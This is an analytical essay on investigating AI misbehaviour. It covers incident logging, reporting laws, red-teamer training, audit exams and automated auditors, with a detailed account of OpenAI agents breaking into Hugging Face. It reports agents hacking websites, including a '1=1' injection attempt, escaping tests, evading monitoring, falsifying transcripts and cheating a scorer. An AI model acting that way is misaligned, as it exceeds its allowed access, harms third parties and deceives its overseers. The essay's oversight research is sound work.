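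AI Investigations objects that the framework by Ezell and colleagues does not cover cases where an agent pursues a goal of its own. This seems too strong, since the framework counts performing an undesirable task as a cognitive error. But "poor decision-making" would not describe Mythos 5's attack on a software project in enough detail. A useful record would also include the results of replays.

Logs need to be kept until somebody asks for them, which may be months after an incident. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's own models had broken into three companies undetected, months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. The break-ins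 happened during tests, and Anthropic still had transcripts, but by default it would have deleted a customer's logs by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

Evidence can also disappear within minutes. AI Investigations warns that shutting down a misbehaving agent may destroy the record of what it was doing. It advises whoever is on duty to revoke the agent's passwords, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only as a last resort.

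### Agents that outsiders found

In 2026 outsiders discovered a large amount of agent activity that no register had recorded. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small volunteer-run German wiki, where agents had shared answers to web-research tasks and ways around their restrictions. The investigators believe that OpenAI had already found the board and said nothing. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

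Transluce then looked for traces of agent activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with limited internet access had apparently used the service to fetch pages for them. The dataset contains about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The earliest is from November 2025, but the evidence is much stronger from March 2026 onwards.

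On 6 March, an agent tried to get statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand, first by requesting them directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally by packing a small program into a web address. In May and June, agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian public health agency. A register limited to cybersecurity tests would have missed these cases, because the agents were only looking up data.

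The investigators also had to work out what the agents had been asked to do. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable et al., 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website in one day. Many combined codes for the 2017–18 school year, victims of racial bullying and four southern states. These codes match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research, about which of the four states had the most school counsellors per victim. One request added the condition "1=1", which is always true, in a failed attempt to make the website's database ignore its normal filters.

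More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI but does not prove one. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of agents running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, but the investigators think they were probably mistaken. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute similar attacks on Canada's national archive to OpenAI, even though the tactics matched.

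One entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* names the models, from MiniMax, GLM and Grok, that tried to get past a US agency's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. In two other entries, the model and operator are unknown, so a clinician could not replay the behaviour on the right model, and nobody would know whom to ask for a correction.

Public traces can also make an incident look milder than it was. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that the attack on the Australian agency had succeeded, but warned that their data were incomplete. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government information. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the public evidence and found that agents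 had entered some organisations' staging sites, which developers use to test changes before publishing them. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data.

### What the companies' own records contain

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had somewhat better access when it compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task.

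METR's list cannot be used to calculate how often models misbehave, because it is selective. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting. The public cases also depend on what companies choose to disclose, which can make a company look more dangerous because it is more open. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may have published more, so its models did not necessarily misbehave seven times as often.

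In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

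The total is certainly far higher than 44. *Scoop*, an Axios report from September (Mills, 2026), cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, including escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most were not known to have caused harm. The count included both successful and failed attempts, and it combined episodes from real use with those from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour.

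A count such as 20,000 episodes is hard to judge without knowing the number of test runs. Mills says the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If there were 200,000 runs, agents misbehaved in 10% of them, but the rate falls to 1% if there were two million. Readers also need to know the test conditions to interpret a rate. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, but the task was impossible without escaping.

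METR proposed in July 2026 that companies systematically log incidents of AI misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the attack that prompted the proposal, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. A company can't log an incident it hasn't detected, so it needs reports from victims as well as from its own staff.

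### Borrowing from aviation and medicine

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses and their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA can't punish them, and it removes names before adding a report to its database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, so people have a reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

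Separating the organisation that collects reports from the one that punishes would suit AI well, and so would collecting reports of near misses. Anonymity is harder to copy, because a report about a model needs the exact version, which identifies the company, whereas a report about an aircraft can be useful without naming the airline. A register could publish the behaviour promptly and give the version only to vetted investigators until the developer has had time to respond. It would also have to protect employees from dismissal, because engineers usually report a fault in their employer's product rather than their own mistake.

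Drug regulators face a problem closer to slow behavioural faults. A side effect may be too rare to appear in trials, and a doctor who sees one case can't tell whether the drug caused it. Regulators therefore accept reports of mere suspicions from doctors and patients, and require manufacturers to pass on serious ones. They seldom know how many people took the drug, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about it:

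reporting ratio = (share of reports about this drug that mention the effect) / (share of reports about other drugs that mention it)

The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose 60 of 500 reports (12%) about one model describe it reinforcing a delusion, compared with 300 of 10,000 reports (3%) about other models. The ratio of 4 would justify an investigation, but it would not mean that the model reinforces delusions four times as often, because a newspaper article could have prompted a burst of complaints, or the model could attract more vulnerable users.

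AI companies could investigate complaints in ways drug regulators usually can't, because they know how many conversations each version has had and could rerun the suspicious situation on a copy of the model. For this to work, a complaint form would have to record the version and date automatically, since few users know which model they were talking to.

Computer security has a way to report faults before they hurt anyone. Researchers who find a weakness in software can often report it privately to the maker, who promises not to sue them and fixes it before they publish. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this practice to general-purpose AI models. They called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. Such a centre would be useful for behavioural faults because models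 trained in similar ways often share them. But behavioural faults can be harder to demonstrate. A single working attack is usually enough to prove a software weakness, whereas a researcher reporting excessive flattery would need to measure how often it occurs and compare that rate with a baseline.

### What the law requires

European and American laws now require some reports, but mainly for serious harm. In June 2026, AI Investigations published a table of the European reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and gave 2 August as their starting date. The table also covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

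| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider | serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | national authorities |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | the provider, normally if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | serious incidents, with the chain of events and a root-cause analysis | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | the European Commission's AI Office |
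| California's SB 53 | developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | the state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | large developers of the most powerful models | safety incidents related to catastrophic risks | 72 hours | the state |

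A company does not generally have to report a persistent behavioural fault that has not led to serious harm. The European definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction only if it directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider of a model with systemic risk might have to report a chatbot's tendency to agree with deluded users if it contributed to a suicide. If the tendency had only been found in tests, it would not qualify as a serious incident, however often it appeared.

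California's law requires developers to report one kind of fault even if nobody is injured. The model must have deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model that persistently hid its actions from its developer could qualify, but one that flattered users or invented sources would not. An agent that probed a stranger's website for school statistics probably wouldn't either, unless it also deceived its developer.

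Deadlines are also hard to apply to slow faults, because they run from the moment a company learns of an incident. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins months before they looked for the cause, and the habit did not become reportable on any particular day. A register for behavioural faults could instead require a report when a model's rate on an agreed test exceeds a fixed limit, or rises by a fixed amount over the previous version. The deadline would then run from the date of the test result, and the report would already include a denominator.

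## Training and testing the people who do the work

Someone would have to investigate the reports in a register, but nobody has yet trained specifically as a model-behaviour clinician. Red-teaming, the nearest existing occupation, teaches some of what a clinician would need, and its pay and working conditions are partly known.

### Who does red-teaming

In-house staff earn the most. Anthropic's job advert *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year to someone who will attack the company's products as a criminal might, for instance through payment fraud or by combining several weaknesses. Applicants need experience of breaking into systems with permission, a record of finding new kinds of attack, and published work. They also need a degree or equivalent experience, but not a professional certificate.

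AI companies also hire contractors through intermediaries, often for their knowledge of a subject. Mercor advertises an *AI Safety Red Teamer* role at $70 to $84 an hour for people in Europe with at least five years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity, investigative journalism or the life sciences. A biologist may recognise a dangerous instruction that an engineer would miss. Mercor treats these workers as independent contractors and can end a project early.

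AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming work open to US residents on 4 December 2026, with medians on individual platforms ranging from $50 to $150. These figures don't measure what contractors actually earn. A contractor at the top of Mercor's range who worked 40 hours every week of the year would make about $175,000, a little over half of Anthropic's lowest salary for the in-house job.

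Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the wider workforce that trains AI models. These workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who train models in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. They worked in technology companies, universities and independent testing firms, or on government projects. The researchers found them through social networks and referrals, so the sample can't represent the whole occupation. It does suggest that some organisations give the work to beginners.

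### Skill, insecurity and distress

Ren and colleagues note that good manual red-teaming takes both knowledge of a subject and a deep understanding of how to probe a model. The second is hard to put in a textbook, which may be why Anthropic asks to see applicants' past attacks. Another employer, advertising on the recruitment site hackajob, wants red-teamers to follow taxonomies and playbooks and to write reports that others can reproduce. A playbook makes different people's results easier to compare, but it covers only the failures somebody has already thought of.

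The interviews in China also revealed problems that skill alone would not solve. Organisations resisted change, and some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after a product was released. Ren and colleagues recommend more research on users and red-teaming throughout development.

The work can be distressing, because a tester who wants to know how a model treats an abuser may have to write the abuser's messages. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with other workers who play a part, and recommends more secure employment and "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of the part after each session. It bases these proposals mainly on the comparison with other professions, and calls for empirical research on red-teamers themselves.

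*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that some companies offer mental health resources, but that workers with insecure jobs or relentless performance targets may be unable to get therapy. It suggests that support from people in similar roles may be among the most effective measures. The employer on hackajob makes its more sensitive projects optional. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on the broader group of American data workers, lists low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protections among their conditions.

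A clinician would read similar material, including conversations with suicidal or deluded users. Training should therefore cover how to handle it, and employers would have to let clinicians decline a case without losing income.

### What red-teaming leaves out

Red-teamers learn to invent inputs the developer did not expect and to record attacks so that an engineer can repeat them. They can do both without finding out why an attack worked. The job in Anthropic's advert involves designing attacks, automating tests and helping turn findings into improvements, but the advert does not mention diagnosing causes. If the company blocks one wording of an attack without finding the cause, the same fault may reappear under another wording.

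Red-teaming is also a poor guide to how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. Suppose an elaborate trick makes a model give dangerous advice in one attempt out of three, but only one conversation in a million contains anything like it. The same model flatters the user in 5% of conversations. In a million conversations, the trick causes less than one failure on average, while the flattery occurs about 50,000 times. The trick may still deserve attention first if the advice could kill someone, but a list of successful attacks would leave out the flattery.

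Some newer jobs come closer to diagnosis. In *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for people who read closely and can spot bugs in transcripts. METR has also begun to place researchers inside leading AI companies to investigate incidents, according to its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. Transluce has offered $310,000 to $500,000 for an engineer to help policymakers, civil society groups and AI companies find out why AI systems act as they do. For one evaluation post, Anthropic requires experience with statistics and counts a background in psychometrics or experimental psychology as an advantage. Employers are already paying for parts of the clinician's job, but each advert describes a different part.

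### What a clinician would need to learn

The table connects each competence to a task in a diagnosis and suggests an exercise for practising it.

| Competence | Task | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | find where the behaviour began and describe it so that others can recognise it | mark the first wrong step in a long agent run, then compare with other readers |
| Experimental design and statistics | plan replays and decide how many to run | test whether a correction has halved the rate of a fault |
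| Training methods | trace a habit to a reward or a set of examples | predict what a flawed reward will teach a small model, then train it |
| Interpretability tools | look for internal signs that the text leaves out | distinguish a real signal from a description that the tool made up |
| Knowledge of the deployment setting | judge who could be hurt, and check the prompts, tools and filters | diagnose the same model in two different products |
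| Interviewing without leading | get answers that don't depend on the questioner | interview an identical copy of a model that another trainee is interviewing |
| Writing reports | let somebody else check the diagnosis | hand the report to a trainee who has to reproduce the fault from it |

The statistics are simple, but people easily underestimate how many runs they need. If a fault occurs in 20% of runs and a correction reduces this to 10%, a clinician needs about 200 runs before the correction and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. With 20 runs before and 20 after, they would usually miss it.

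In the interviewing exercise, two trainees would question identical copies of a model, which is impossible with a human patient. If they got very different answers, they could repeat the interviews enough times to allow for chance and see how much of the difference came from their own questions.

Few people will be good at all seven. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, likewise says that auditing how organisations manage AI takes a combination of technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills that one person does not naturally have. A sensible curriculum would teach every clinician to read transcripts, design replays and write reports, and let them specialise in the rest. A team investigating a mental-health chatbot could then include one person who knows interpretability and another who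 has worked with patients in crisis.

### Fellowships, degrees and certificates

People who want to investigate model behaviour mostly learn by doing research. MATS matches trainees with experienced mentors, including Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's model psych team. Anthropic also has a fellowship, and several of its fellows led the work on AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden faults for testing investigators. A project like this teaches experimental design and the use of tools, and the finished paper is public evidence of ability. But the mentor and reviewers judge one project, often on a question the fellow has studied for months, so their judgement does not show whether the fellow could diagnose an unfamiliar model.

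People can also enter the field by volunteering. Three of the five incident investigations that Transluce listed in the autumn of 2026 were posts on its volunteer blog. Volunteers learn by working on real cases, but their diagnoses are hard to check when the model is unknown.

Universities test some of the necessary skills separately, in courses on statistics, machine learning or psychology. A student could pass all these courses without having to decide whether a fault lies in a model's weights or in the product built on them.

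Professional associations offer certificates to people who check AI systems on behalf of organisations. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, has one in AI auditing for people who already hold an auditing qualification. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, has one in AI governance. Both rely on multiple-choice exams covering subjects such as governance, risk and the management of AI systems. These exams can test whether someone knows what an audit should include, but not whether they can find out what is wrong with a model.

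The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says it is hard to tell how good existing certifications are in AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It adds that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues such a certification.

### The British plan for an assurance profession

The government estimated that 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain, in a market worth about £1 billion in 2024. Employers told the government they struggled to find people with all the necessary skills, but nobody had established exactly which skills the work required.

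The roadmap discusses three ways to improve quality: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It favours starting with individuals, because technical standards for the processes are still emerging and the firms offer very different services. It suggests auditing as a possible first specialism to certify, since auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

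In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to prepare the ground. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from the professional body for computing that leads the consortium, lists what it should produce in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners
- requirements for the information that assurers need from the companies they assess
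- recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework work abroad
- recommendations on the growth of the profession

The work on information may help clinicians most, because clinicians and assurers both need access to logs and model versions. The skills framework may help less, because it starts from cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, and neither the roadmap nor BCS mentions experimental psychology or interpretability. The consortium's core members include standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no organisation whose main work is investigating model behaviour. An assurer could therefore qualify by checking that a company has a procedure for handling faults, without being able to diagnose a fault. The consortium could address this by making diagnosis a specialism with a practical exam.

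### A practical exam with healthy models

Examiners can plant faults in some models and ask candidates to diagnose them without saying which models are faulty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a small test of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

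Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time. The test was easier than many real cases because the saboteurs did not try to hide their sabotage.

Two healthy models are also too few to measure false alarms. An examiner who wrongly diagnoses a disorder in half of all healthy models has a one-in-four chance of judging both correctly. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate's false-alarm rate is below 10%, an exam would need 29 healthy models, and the candidate would have to judge all of them correctly. At Bowman's pace of 24 minutes per model, the healthy models alone would take nearly 12 hours. An exam board could spread the cases over several days or accept a less precise result for each candidate.

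False alarms cause more trouble in practice than in an exam where half the models are faulty. Suppose a clinician detects 80% of cases of a fault but also diagnoses it in 10% of healthy models. If 50 out of 1,000 models have the fault, the clinician will correctly diagnose 40 of them but also misdiagnose 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only about 30% of the positive diagnoses will be right.

AuditBench could supply some of the faulty models. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russian interests, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. Every model has a fault, so the collection can't be used to measure false alarms. The scoring is also generous, because an investigator may make ten guesses about each model. The list of behaviours is public, so a candidate who memorised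 it and named ten at random would be right 71% of the time. A professional exam would need unpublished faults and should accept only one main diagnosis.

It should also include faults outside the weights, and cases in which nothing is wrong:

- a model that a bad system prompt has made dishonest
- an agent whose tool returns false data
- a healthy model that a faulty automated grader has reported as ill
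- a model with an odd but harmless habit

Even a control model may have a fault that nobody planted. One of the benign models in Anthropic's test gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. If examiners can reproduce such a fault, they should credit the candidate who reported it rather than count a false alarm.

Candidates should earn marks for ruling out other causes and for proposing a correction that works when the examiners apply it. They should also state how confident they are in their diagnosis. Examiners could score this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the fault exists and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate who gives 90% to a fault loses 0.01 points if it exists and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time loses 0.25 on each case, so candidates can't do well by refusing to commit.

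Passing the exam would still not prove that someone can diagnose a fault that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the kind of narrow training they used may leave clearer traces than faults in real models do. The exam board would have to follow successful candidates into practice and check whether the corrections they recommend work.

### How well automated auditors do

By the time a profession exists, AI may be doing much of the work. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents for auditing models. One investigates a single model in depth, another builds tests for a given behaviour, and the third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. The table compares their results with later ones.

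| Task for the automated auditor | Success |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden objective that human teams had looked for in an earlier auditing game, working alone | 13% of attempts |
| The same task, combining the findings of many agents | 42% of attempts |
| Build a test that separates models with a given planted behaviour from models without it | 88% of attempts |
| Discover ten planted behaviours through a broad search | 7 of 10 |
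| Identify the fault in AuditBench models by ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| The same task with the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Flag the three saboteurs in Anthropic's 2026 test without human help | 1 of 3 |

The AuditBench figures probably understate what the best auditors can do now, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The figures also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

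Extra tools sometimes made the investigator less successful. When the investigator could push a model's internal activity towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. The most effective tool was a simpler one that had another model write many different openings for the model under examination to continue.

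Some of the agents' mistakes resemble those of an inexperienced clinician. Anthropic found that its investigator agent fixated on early hypotheses. In AuditBench, one planted fault made a model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Agents that had summaries directly describing this behaviour still mistook it for flattery.

Automated auditors can also repeat the same auditing game, which a person can't do after learning the answer. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each tool. This makes agents useful for comparing methods that human clinicians might then adopt.

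Bowman's contribution to the sabotage test shows what a person could still add in January 2026. The agent's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into a report. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A better-designed agent could probably do the same, so this advantage may not last. People will still have to decide which behaviours are harmful enough to correct.

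This division of labour could make the human part of the job harder. If a machine does the routine searching and passes on the worst transcripts, the people who remain will read little else. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* adds that automation may make their work less visible and take money away from supporting their wellbeing.

### Who checks the automated examiner

An automated auditor's verdict can depend on the background material it is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, the target model acts in it, and a judge scores the result. They looked at coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks, and ran most combinations of models and background material 20 times.

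When the auditor could read transcripts of the target taking a test of cheating, cheating scores rose in all four auditor-target pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A summary of the test without transcripts produced most of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the scores in two pairs, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The target models were the same throughout, so such a score measures what a particular auditor can provoke, not how often the model cheats in use.

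The judges are another source of error. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5, which refused to judge many of the transcripts, and then switched to a panel of three other models. The panel's agreement was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale similar to kappa.

Human raters can check a sample of the AI judges' labels. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people independently labelled 100 of the responses that a panel of AI judges had scored. The panel's agreement on whether a response was permissive, measured by kappa, was 0.71 with one person and 0.81 with the other, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.68. The panel therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for that question, but people and AI judges can agree because they have overlooked the same thing.

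An automated detector can also apply its rule correctly and still miss the behaviour that matters. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a test in which a calculator gave models corrupted answers. The detector checked whether the models visibly reran the calculation. Some models used a different number, often the right one, without mentioning the discrepancy. Such replacements made up 10% to 85% of the faults that the researchers could classify. A detector that checks only for repeated calculations misses both that these models recovered from the error and that they concealed it from the user.

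An AI examiner may cheat. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of fault, including sycophancy. Anthropic had learned that Claude can cheat at such work by fetching test answers from a remote server and by selecting favourable results, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts for cheating. Using a model makes it practical to review that many transcripts, but a model from the same family as the agents may share their blind spots.

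An automated examiner should take the same blind exam as human candidates, with healthy models included, and retake it whenever its underlying model, instructions or tools change. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless, because checking only the transcripts it flagged would not reveal the faults it missed.

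## Access, independence and standards

Even a fully qualified clinician would need permission to examine a model from the company that owns it, and the company often decides what clinicians may publish. Sociologists who study professions consider this kind of control over work at least as important as skill.

### Whether model diagnosis is a profession

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis means putting a client's problem into one of the profession's categories. Inference is the reasoning professionals need when the diagnosis does not settle the treatment. Occupations compete for what Abbott called jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a kind of problem. Around 1900, for instance, American clergymen, neurologists and psychiatrists competed to deal with people's everyday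 personal problems.

People who investigate model behaviour already make diagnoses, and choosing a correction takes considerable inference. Treatment is harder for outsiders, because only the developer can retrain a model whose weights it keeps private. No profession has established a claim to this work. After Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled its target's, Irregular blamed the controls on internet access, which are a security engineer's responsibility. Anthropic also found a fault in the model itself, which would fall to a clinician for AI models.

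Harold Wilensky compared the histories of 18 American occupations in "The Professionalization of Everyone?" (1964). Typically, people first began to do the work full time, then founded a training school, formed an association, won legal protection and adopted a formal code of ethics. Model diagnosis has completed only the first step. Research fellowships provide some of the training that a school would, and the British consortium is preparing a code of ethics for the broader field of assurance.

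Eliot Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that a profession differs from other occupations because the state lets it control its own work. Magali Sarfatti Larson described in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) how occupations gained control of a market by standardising their training and limiting who could sell the service. Model diagnosis has neither kind of control, because a few employers decide who is qualified and also own the models to be examined. A sick person can go to another doctor, but a model can be examined only by people its developer accepts.

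### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn when a company sets the terms. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study their behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) present the results in a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

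The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

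The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how to correct it and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, all of which a clinician would want to know. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing another attack.

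The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

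They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. The test contributed too, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs had no permitted solution.

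The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, a clinician who relies on transcripts now has to check whether the model could have altered them.

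### How more evidence changed the diagnosis

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she had got wrong, including her assumption before the investigation that a few agents were stealing answers. She says the team discovered the attempts to falsify transcripts only on its second-to-last day. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whatever else they had done. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigators had published after the planned two days, they would probably have described those aims wrongly.

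The investigators could not run replays on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they could not test how the agents would have behaved with solvable tasks or without the message board. Their account of the agents' motives depends on what the agents wrote, supported by the agents' actions. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still do these experiments if the company allowed it.

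The three investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

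### How OpenAI's own report differed

OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day that covered a much longer period. Agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a day after agents had broken further into its own systems. Most of this was outside the investigators' remit because of its date or because it concerned OpenAI's response.

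OpenAI's account also gives more detail about causes. The research model had been trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that training had inadvertently contributed to the behaviour. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. This fits the idea that impossible tasks drove the cheating. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether training contributed, and the investigators did not see the company's report before it came out.

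The two reports also describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI calls their actions a by-product of trying to solve the test, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents put most of their effort into making cheating look legitimate. Both descriptions could be true, but they suggest different corrections. Removing impossible tasks might be enough for a model that cheats only when it is stuck, but a model that has learned to disguise cheating probably needs different training as well.

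Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt and the agents' actual messages. An outside clinician would need both to check OpenAI's account.

### What the critics objected to

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also think three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. Common Dreams, describing a Guardian article on the case by two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, says the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, although the investigators had found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

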